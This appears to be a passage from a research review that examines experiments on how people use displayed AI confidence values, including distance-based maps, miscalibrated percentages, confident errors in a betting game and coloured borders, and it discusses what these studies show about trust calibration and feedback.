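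The score was also least reliable where users would most need a warning. The skin classifier's accuracy fell from 92% on the kind of image it was built for to 74% on a second collection of skin lesions. One of the detection programs flagged only about 10% of the images in that collection, though it flagged all the face photographs. A user with an image from the second collection would usually have seen a high score next to a label with about a one-in-four chance of being wrong.

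### Distance to the centre of a class

In one recent experiment, the displayed confidence did come from a distance. Lee and Tok (2025), in *Towards Uncertainty Aware Task Delegation and Human-AI Collaborative Decision-Making*, built a program that rates the quality of stroke patients' movement from videos of them raising a hand to the mouth, as if drinking. They compared a display that gave the highest class probability as a number with one that showed the patient as a dot on a map. The map also showed the most similar past patients around the dot and the centre of each class, which is the average position of its cases. Users could click on a past patient to see images and other details.

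The confidence value behind the map takes three steps:

1. Measure the distance d from the patient to the centre of each class, inside the neural network's internal representation.
2. Turn each distance into a closeness, 1 − d/d_max, where d_max is the largest distance observed.
3. Apply softmax to the closeness values, so that they add up to 1.

This differs from distance to the boundary, as a one-dimensional example shows. Put the centre of "good movement" at 2, the centre of "poor movement" at −2 and the boundary halfway between them at 0, and let d_max be 5:

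| Patient's position | Distance from the boundary | Distances to the two centres | Confidence in "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.8 and 2.2 | 52% |
| 2 | 2 | 0 and 4 | 69% |
| 20 | 20 | 18 and 22 | 69% |

A patient at the centre of the class and one far beyond it get the same confidence, because after softmax only the difference between the two distances matters. Unlike distance from the boundary, this confidence therefore doesn't increase for an extreme position, but it also doesn't show users that the position is extreme. The map could show this if it placed the third patient's dot far from both centres. In a real network, the boundary also need not lie halfway between the centres, so the network can assign a patient to one class even when the patient is closer to the centre of the other.

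This confidence value also isn't a calibrated probability. If no distance exceeds d_max, it can't go above 73% with two classes or 58% with three, however reliable the prediction is.

That ceiling affects the claim that the distance-based value identifies uncertain cases better than the class probability does. Lee and Tok tried cut-offs from 0 to 1, replaced the program's rating with a therapist's whenever the confidence was below the cut-off, and averaged the results. The distance-based value scored 93.6 out of 100 and the class probability 82.9. But at every cut-off above the ceiling, all the ratings came from the therapist, and Lee and Tok counted the therapist's ratings as correct. A value that never gets high would therefore do well on this test even if it ranked the patients poorly.

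The user study analysed 27 people, of whom nine were therapists with experience of stroke patients and 18 were other health workers or students. Everyone used both displays, for 14 videos each. Their decisions divided as follows:

| | Number only | Map with past patients |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a right rating | 56.6% | 63.0% |
| Rejected a wrong rating and were right | 9.5% | 11.4% |
| Followed a wrong rating (over-reliance) | 13.0% | 14.0% |
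| Rejected a right rating (under-reliance) | 20.9% | 11.6% |
| Total right | 66.1% | 74.3% |

The share of correct decisions was 8.2 points higher with the map, almost entirely because people rejected fewer correct ratings. Over-reliance did not fall significantly (p = .27). The paper's summary also reports a 7.14-point drop in changes from a right answer to a wrong one, but this applies only to the 12 people who had first experimented with confidence cut-offs. Among all participants, the drop was about 2 points and not significant.

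About half of the 8.2 points may have nothing to do with the display, because the map group was more accurate before seeing the program's ratings: about 71%, compared with 67% in the number group. With the ratings, accuracy rose about 3 points in the map group and fell about 1 point in the number group. The therapists, whose opinion matters most in practice, became slightly less accurate with both displays.

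The map group had a different confidence value, a picture and examples of past patients, so the improvement could have come from seeing similar patients rather than from the distance. Eleven participants preferred the number, nine preferred the map and seven preferred neither.

### When the person is unsure and the model is not

Other experiments from 2025 have paid more attention to the user's own confidence. *Why not both?* (2025) reused the census task, with the income limit raised to $100,000 to allow for inflation. The paper gives the number of participants as 120 in its summary and 112 in its methods. Participants stated how sure they were of their own answer before seeing one of four displays:

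- the model's prediction;
- the prediction and its probability;
- both of these, plus how often the model correctly identifies people in each income group;
- all of the above, plus the importance of each feature.

The researchers picked 56 profiles, split equally into four groups by whether people tended to be sure and whether the model was sure. They counted the model as sure when its confidence was above 80% and unsure when it was below 65%.

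Displaying the probability improved accuracy, even without feature importance. In three of the four display conditions, the gains came mainly from profiles on which the participant was unsure and the model was confident. Feature importance did help people understand the model.

This result conflicts less with the 2020 one than it seems to, because the two studies chose their profiles differently. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy chose profiles by the model's confidence alone, and mostly the same profiles were hard for people and for the model. In *Why not both?*, the researchers deliberately included profiles that were hard for people but easy for the model, and these made up a quarter of the set. The experiment shows what a display can do in such cases, but not how common they are in real work.

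The paper also describes a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people and the model were about equally accurate alone. When people saw the model's prediction and confidence, the two together did better than either alone, so the 2020 finding of no gain does not always hold. Adding explanations did not improve results further.

Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, reanalysed two earlier studies in which 242 people judged loan or job applications with help from a classifier. When the classifier was right, high displayed confidence nearly tripled the odds that the person was also right. Among people who also saw a general summary of the model, accuracy in these cases rose from about 49% to 73%.

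But everyone in the analysis saw a confidence value. Applications that are easy for the classifier are probably easier for people too, so participants might have judged the high-confidence ones better even without the display. The loan study was also designed so that the classifier was wrong as often as it was right at each confidence level, so following its high-confidence predictions would not have improved anyone's overall accuracy.

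Cau and Spano calculated the "confidence" for each loan applicant from entropy, so it was not a probability either. They put it on a scale from 0 to 100 and counted anything below 44.3 as low. They do not report what participants thought it meant.

### Matching the order of the person's own confidence

If the value of a display depends on what the user already believes, calibrating the classifier alone may not be enough. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, the 2023 paper mentioned at the start, argues this mathematically. Suppose a doctor and a classifier are each at least as confident of illness in one group of patients as in another. Their confidence values are aligned if the first group has at least as large a share of ill patients. Without alignment, the best decisions can require the doctor to trust the classifier less when it is more confident.

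Here is an invented example with 100 patients in each cell:

| | Classifier gives a 40% chance of illness | Classifier gives a 60% chance of illness |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor leans towards "healthy" | 20 are ill | 80 are ill |
| Doctor leans towards "ill" | 60 are ill | 40 are ill |

The classifier is perfectly calibrated: 80 of the 200 patients with a displayed 40% chance of illness are ill, as are 120 of the 200 with a displayed 60% chance. But among patients the doctor suspects are ill, those with a higher displayed chance are less likely to be ill.

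This could happen if nervousness raises some patients' blood pressure in the clinic. The doctor and the classifier both rely on the same misleading reading, and these patients are in the bottom right cell. In the bottom left cell, the doctor has noticed a symptom that is missing from the classifier's input.

A doctor would be most accurate if she followed the classifier for patients she thinks are healthy and did the opposite for patients she thinks are ill, keeping her diagnosis when the classifier disagrees and dropping it when the classifier agrees. No sensible doctor would discover this rule, though it would let her diagnose 70% of all patients correctly. If she always followed the classifier, she would diagnose 60% correctly.

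The authors propose calibrating the classifier separately for each level of the doctor's own confidence, and they prove that this is enough to make the two orderings consistent. In the example, a doctor who leans towards "healthy" would see 20% or 80%, and one who leans towards "ill" would see 60% or 40%. The doctor could then be right about 70% of the patients by following the displayed value. However, she has to give her opinion before seeing that value, and the system needs enough past cases at each level of her confidence to calculate it.

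A raw distance can't reflect the doctor's opinion in this way, because it stays the same whatever she thinks. If a designer adjusted the value to reflect her opinion, it would no longer be a distance.

### Crowd workers and instant feedback

Most of these participants were crowd workers or students doing unfamiliar tasks, so they probably didn't know things the classifier didn't. A low confidence value is most useful to people who do have such knowledge. A doctor can also examine the patient again or order a test, while a crowd worker with a census profile has no such options. However, the nine therapists in the stroke study had relevant expertise, and neither display made them more accurate.

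Immediate feedback probably makes the displays more helpful. In the census experiment of 2020 and the experiment with three classifiers, participants learned the right answer after every decision, so they could work out how far to trust "9 times out of 10" or dark green. A doctor may wait months to learn whether Boris fell ill, and may never learn what happened to the patients she sent home.

Small groups make it hard to detect modest effects. A repeat of the census task with 40 profiles per person would need roughly 90 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point rise in accuracy, even if everyone were equally skilled. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy had 36 in each group for their main comparison and nine for the explanation.

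### From displayed probability to displayed distance

None of these experiments showed participants the distance from the decision boundary. The finding about shared errors still applies to such a display because it doesn't depend on how confidence is shown.

The finding that people switch more at high confidence may partly apply to distance. With a straight boundary and a threshold of one half, distance and predicted probability rank cases in the same order, so someone who follows the model on the top-ranked cases would follow it on the same cases with either display. But participants in the 2020 experiment read a plain statement of how often the model was correct. A person who is right 65% of the time can compare that with "9 times out of 10". To compare it with "1.0 from the boundary", she would need a scale on the display or enough feedback to learn one. The nine people with the bar chart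 saw a form of the score for 60 profiles, with feedback each time, and showed no sign of learning to use it.

The effect sizes do not carry over to distance displays, since even probability displays produced different results depending on the task and the classifier. These experiments also do not show how people would treat a large distance for an unfamiliar case. The 2020 profiles all came from the same census as the training data, so participants never saw a profile like case C, for which a distance display would look most reassuring. Park and colleagues did use unfamiliar inputs, but they designed their score to be low for such inputs.

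The experiments also provide little evidence about moved thresholds. In the 2020 study, the model always predicted the more probable answer, so low confidence and a close decision were equivalent. They differ at the clinic's cut-off of 30%, where a doctor who had learned to follow the model when the number was large might trust a large distance too much.

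## Experiments with misleading confidence: do people notice and adjust?

Case C's distance of 10.7 is misleading because it makes an unsupported label look safe. Experiments on misleading confidence have used percentages or coloured borders instead of distances. Their results differ on whether people adjust, mostly because participants in some experiments had a much better chance of finding out that the confidence was misleading than participants in others.

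### Ten points too high or too low

In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (later retitled *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence*), Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 126 people to say whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants chose a city, saw a system's answer with its confidence shown as a percentage and a pointer on a coloured bar, and then gave a final answer. The system was a script that was right 70% of the time for everyone. The three groups of 42 people differed only in the confidence they were shown, which averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, with individual values within 15 points of the average.

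Participants judged ten practice photographs, filled in a survey and judged 30 more. They never learned the right answers, and the paper mentions no bonus for accuracy.

Survey participants judged whether their system was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, with each term explained. Only 12 of the 42 people with the underconfident system answered correctly, as did 11 of the 42 with the overconfident one. Random guessing among the three options would average 14 correct answers out of 42. Most people thought their system was well calibrated, and trust ratings did not differ significantly between the groups.

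Participants could hardly have done better with only ten practice answers. The overconfident system implied that about eight were right, when seven were. Even someone who knew every answer would need roughly 140 photographs to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that small.

The percentages still changed people's decisions. When participants first disagreed with the system, they switched to its answer 57% of the time if it was calibrated, 70% if it was overconfident and 40% if it was underconfident. The version of the system accounted for 23% of the variation between people in how often they switched (η² = 0.23).

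Participants' accuracy rose by 11.9 percentage points with the calibrated system, but by only 7.2 with the overconfident one and 6.5 with the underconfident one. People working alone classify about 65% of these photographs correctly, so the calibrated group probably reached about 77%, above the system's 70%. In Zhang, Liao and Bellamy's census task, people were not more accurate than the model.

### What a warning changed

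For a second experiment, Li and colleagues recruited another 126 people and told them before the practice round whether their system was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Participants also received feedback on each practice photograph and an accuracy summary at the end of the round. As in the first experiment, they received no feedback on the 30 photographs that counted.

This time, 76% of the underconfident group and 74% of the overconfident group described their system correctly. About a quarter got it wrong, which is surprising because they had read the answer a few minutes earlier and ticked a box to confirm that they understood it.

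Participants understandably trusted the overconfident system's percentages less than in the first experiment (4.2 against 4.9 on a seven-point scale). They also trusted its answers less (4.4 against 5.2), although the answers were as accurate as before. Trust in the underconfident system's answers dropped too, from 5.0 to 4.4, even though participants now knew that it was right more often than its percentages indicated. Li and colleagues suggest that people judge a system as they would a coworker, seeing too much confidence as arrogance and too little as a lack of skill.

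Converting the published rates into numbers of photographs shows what the warning did to decisions. The figures are averages per person for the 30 photographs, and they assume that people changed their answers only to follow the system:

| System | Warning | Own errors corrected | Right answers lost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underconfident | No | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Underconfident | Yes | 4.1 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
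| Calibrated | No | 5.7 | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| Calibrated | Yes | 5.7 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| Overconfident | No | 5.6 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| Overconfident | Yes | 4.1 | 1.7 | 2.4 |

With the overconfident system, people who had read the warning changed half as many right answers to wrong ones, but they also corrected fewer of their own errors. They followed the system less whether it was right or wrong, so their net gain hardly changed. With the underconfident system, the warning did not significantly change people's decisions.

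The warning's wording may be partly to blame. Its example of overconfidence was a system that shows 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, when the actual gap was 10. A participant who subtracted 20 points from a displayed 80% would get 60%, which is below the 65% accuracy that people reach alone, and would sensibly keep her own answer. Subtracting 10 would give 70%, which is a reason to switch. Li and colleagues did not test a warning that gave the correct 10-point gap.

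### Five confident errors in a betting game

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, showed each participant 60 questions, each with a system's answer and its confidence as a percentage. Participants judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgement, and immediately saw whether they had won or lost. The questions had invented premises, so the percentage was the only clue.

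On normal questions, the system was right 70% of the time. Its confidence was between 45% and 85% when it was right and between 20% and 55% when it was wrong. Every answer above 55% was therefore right, so the system wasn't calibrated in the usual sense, although the researchers call it calibrated. A player who worked out this pattern could judge about 91% of the answers correctly. The 39 people who saw only normal questions reached 92% from question 19 onwards, so they had evidently learned that an answer with 60% confidence was almost certainly right.

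Another 30 people saw ten normal questions, then five wrong answers with a confidence of 70% to 100%, then 45 normal questions. Their average bet was 5 cents, against 7 cents for people who saw only normal questions. In a comparison of each person's bets before and after the errors, the drop was 1.4 cents. After the errors, they earned 4.0 cents per question instead of 5.2.

Another 40 people saw five correct answers with only 10% to 40% confidence at the same point in the game. This reduced their trust, as measured by their bets, clearly less than the confident errors did, but their earnings fell almost as far, to 4.2 cents per question.

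Dhuliawala and colleagues also varied the number of confident errors. The table covers questions from the 19th onwards:

| Confident errors | Average bet to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Correct judgements to question 40 | Correct judgements after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% |
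| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% |

One error did not significantly affect how much money people bet (p = 0.24), but three errors did. After five errors, people's ability to judge which answers to believe had almost recovered by the last 20 questions, but the amount they bet had not recovered at all.

It is debatable whether this caution was a mistake. It cost money because the errors had stopped, but the participants had no way of knowing that. Five of the first 15 answers had been wrong despite high confidence, and a real system with that record might well fail again.

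Distrust also spread to other kinds of question. When 62 people played with a mixture of trivia and maths questions, and only one kind included confident errors, their bets dropped by 0.94 cents on that kind and 0.53 cents on the other. A doctor who catches a classifier making confident errors about children might likewise trust it less with adults, even if it is no worse with them.

### Learning to correct the number

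In *Learning to Trust*, ZhaoBin Li and Steyvers (2026) gave people longer to get used to misleading confidence that followed a fixed pattern. (Jingshu Li led the city study.) The 200 participants watched coloured dots for one second, 50 times. Each time, an AI said which colour was most common and gave its confidence as a percentage, rounded to the nearest 10. Participants judged whether the AI was right and were told the answer immediately. They earned $1.25 plus 1 cent per correct judgement.

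The colours were in fact equally common, so participants could learn only from the percentages and the feedback. The AI was "right" half the time. There were four versions, and each participant saw one. The typical confidence values below are calculated from the settings of the experiment:

| Version | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | Correct judgements, first 10 trials | Correct judgements, last 10 trials |
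|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

People who saw the overconfident version accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten trials but only 19% in the last ten. In those last ten trials, they still accepted 92% of its right answers. The reversed version, in which high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong, was much harder. In the last 20 trials, 44% of the people who saw it were still right at most 60% of the time, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other versions.

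Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model that treats people as if they went through four steps:

1. Convert the displayed confidence c into log-odds, log(c/(1 − c)). This is zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it.
2. Multiply the log-odds by a sensitivity to confidence, w, and add a baseline trust, b. The result is the log-odds of the person's own belief, v, that the AI is right: log(v/(1 − v)) = b + w × log(c/(1 − c)).
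3. Compare the belief with the outcome, g, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The difference, g − v, is the surprise.
4. Change b by a fraction of the surprise, and change w by a fraction of the surprise multiplied by the log-odds from step 1.

The fractions in step 4 are the learning rates. The model has separate rates for baseline trust and sensitivity, and for when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

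On average, people started with baseline trust b = 0.60 and sensitivity w = 0.69, so if the AI displayed 90%, they would be about 89% sure it was right. If it was wrong, b would fall to 0.19 and w to 0.59, using the average learning rates for the overconfident version (0.46 for baseline trust and 0.05 for sensitivity after a wrong answer). The next time the AI displayed 90%, they would be only 82% sure.

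If the answer had been right, the rates would have been 0.29 for baseline trust and 0.55 for sensitivity. With the overconfident version, people mainly learned from errors to trust the AI less overall, and from right answers to pay more attention to the percentage. The pattern was reversed with the underconfident version, where right answers given with little confidence raised baseline trust and people learned from wrong answers that very low percentages were informative.

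By the last trial, baseline trust had dropped to −1.9 with the overconfident version and risen to 2.5 with the underconfident one. Sensitivity had risen to between 2.7 and 2.9 in all versions except the reversed one. With these averages, a person starts to believe the overconfident AI at a displayed confidence of about 66%, when the best cut-off was 75%, and the underconfident AI at about 29%, when the best cut-off was 25%. People had corrected most of the error in 50 trials.

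With the reversed version, successful learners ended with a sensitivity of −2.15, which means they had learned to read the percentage in reverse. The others ended near zero, so on average they had stopped using it. Ignoring it was still better than following it, which would have made them wrong almost every time.

The task was easier than most real ones in two ways. The percentages separated right from wrong answers so cleanly that a perfect player would have been right 97% of the time. The AI also made about 25 errors in 50 trials, while a classifier that is right 95% of the time would make only two or three, giving users far fewer errors to learn from.

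### Small errors, random outcomes and green borders

In the 2025 study by Nizri and colleagues, mentioned at the start, people did not respond to a smaller error even with feedback. In the rain task, 150 people saw 20 forecasts as probabilities, said how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity, and then saw whether it rained. In the loan task, 175 people decided whether to approve 20 loans and could win or lose up to 10 cents on each. The uncalibrated model was off by about 9 percentage points on average for rain and 6 for loans. Calibration cut both errors to less than 1 point, but people's decisions followed the calibrated and uncalibrated predictions about equally closely.

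One group in each task saw probabilities paired with outcomes that the researchers had picked at random. This group trusted the model least, and its decisions followed the model's predictions significantly less closely than those of the group that saw the same kind of probabilities with real outcomes. Seeing twenty outcomes was therefore enough for people to respond when the probabilities were unrelated to the outcomes, but not when they were off by 6 to 9 points.

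The prospect-theory correction brought people's decisions closer to the predictions by showing misleading probabilities. People tend to treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher, so the correction exaggerated probabilities in both directions to offset this. By the researchers' formula, a calibrated 80% appears on the screen as about 94%, and 90% appears as more than 99%. A user who kept records would find that about one in five of the predictions shown as 94% was wrong. The study measured how closely decisions followed the predictions, which does not show that the decisions were better.

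Two papers from a 2025 conference in Hawaii tested a simpler display, a coloured border around each image. In the first, *Exploring User Evaluations of Machine Learning Models*, Meyers, Murry and colleagues analysed written comments from 130 people who had checked a classifier's labels for cats and dogs. Participants had 15 seconds for each screen of 15 images, about three of them mislabelled. A green border meant a confidence of at least 80%, and a yellow one meant less. Participants started with a $10 bonus, lost 25 cents for every image left with a wrong label, and saw their results after each of ten rounds.

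Some participants had a classifier that was highly confident whether it was right or wrong. They wrote more often than people with a better-calibrated classifier that they distrusted it and had checked every image themselves. The better-calibrated group wrote more often that their classifier was accurate when confident and that they had used the colours. One person in that group had been losing money until they decided to rely on the classifier and check only the images with yellow borders. But the two groups were about equally likely to call their classifier accurate or inaccurate. Meyers and colleagues counted any difference above 30% as notable and did not test whether it could be due to chance.

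The second paper, *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria* (Harris, Capiola and colleagues), cites earlier experiments in which inaccurate but confident classifiers received the lowest trust ratings and led to the worst performance. The new experiment tested what happens when a classifier's errors come with a warning. All the errors had yellow warning borders, but for half of the 130 participants the errors were on cats and dogs, and for the other half they were on animals the classifier had never been trained to recognise, such as squirrels.

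The squirrels resemble case C with a working warning. People who saw them responded faster but corrected fewer errors. They also felt that they better understood how the classifier worked (p = 0.039), but were no more willing to rely on it. The difference in felt understanding was one of four comparisons of ratings and would not be significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. Even an accurate warning about an unfamiliar case therefore does not ensure that people correct the label.

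### Why the results conflict

The studies differ in several ways at once:

| Task | Confidence shown | When people saw outcomes | Decisions | What was wrong with the confidence | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City photographs | Percentage and bar | Never, or only in practice | 40 | About 10 points too high or low throughout | Few noticed without a warning |
| Betting game | Percentage | After each decision | 60 | Up to nine confident errors in a row, or five hesitant right answers | Lower bets, even at the end |
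| Coloured dots | Percentage | After each decision | 50 | Large, fixed shift or reversal | Most corrected a shift, but many failed with the reversal |
| Rain and loans | Probability | After each decision | 20 | 6 to 9 points on average | No detectable change |
| Cats and dogs | Green or yellow border | After each round | 150 | High confidence on right and wrong labels alike | Less use of the colours |

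Feedback explains only part of the conflict, because the rain and loan tasks also had feedback. The size of the error also matters, since people need to see many outcomes to detect a small gap. Twenty loans are too few to reveal a 6-point gap, while a few wrong answers at 90% confidence are easy to notice.

The error also has to be consistent for people to correct it. People who saw the same shift on every trial could correct it by moving their cut-off. In the betting game, the errors came and went, so what people learned from them no longer applied, and acting on it cost them money.

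A distance display could have either kind of error. Moving the clinic's threshold to 30% consistently makes "high risk" classifications look more certain than they are, so a doctor with enough feedback could learn to discount those distances. Case C is harder because the doctor would have to learn to trust moderate distances and doubt extreme ones. The learning model cannot describe this pattern because it only allows a user's belief to keep rising, keep falling or stay flat as the displayed value increases. None of these experiments tested whether people can learn such a rule.

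### When outcomes arrive late or never

In the city study, Li and colleagues withheld feedback from the final round because real users often don't get any. Their first experiment is therefore the best guide to what would happen in a clinic where results take years. It suggests that doctors would not notice a moderate error in the confidence values and so would follow the classifier too often or too rarely.

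The learning in the dots experiment depends on seeing outcomes, and Li and Steyvers expect it to be harder when these are late or missing. The loss of trust in the betting game also depends on outcomes, since a confident error can't reduce trust if nobody discovers it. Some errors are more likely to be discovered than others. If the classifier confidently labels Boris "low risk" and he has a heart attack, his doctor will probably hear about it. If it hesitantly and correctly labels Anna "high risk" and the doctor overrules it, years may pass before anyone finds out that the label was right.

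Acting on a label can also permanently hide whether it was correct. A bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid their loans. If a doctor treats Boris because of a "high risk" label and he stays well, the doctor can't tell whether the treatment worked or the label was wrong. In both cases, users get clear feedback mainly about labels on one side of the boundary.

One remedy is to let users practise on old cases with known outcomes. The dots experiment took a median of nine minutes, so a clinic could easily find time for 50 past patients. But Li and Steyvers tested people in a single session with feedback throughout, so it is unclear whether the learning would last once the feedback stopped. The practice set would also have to include patients like C, but a clinic's records may contain very few of them.
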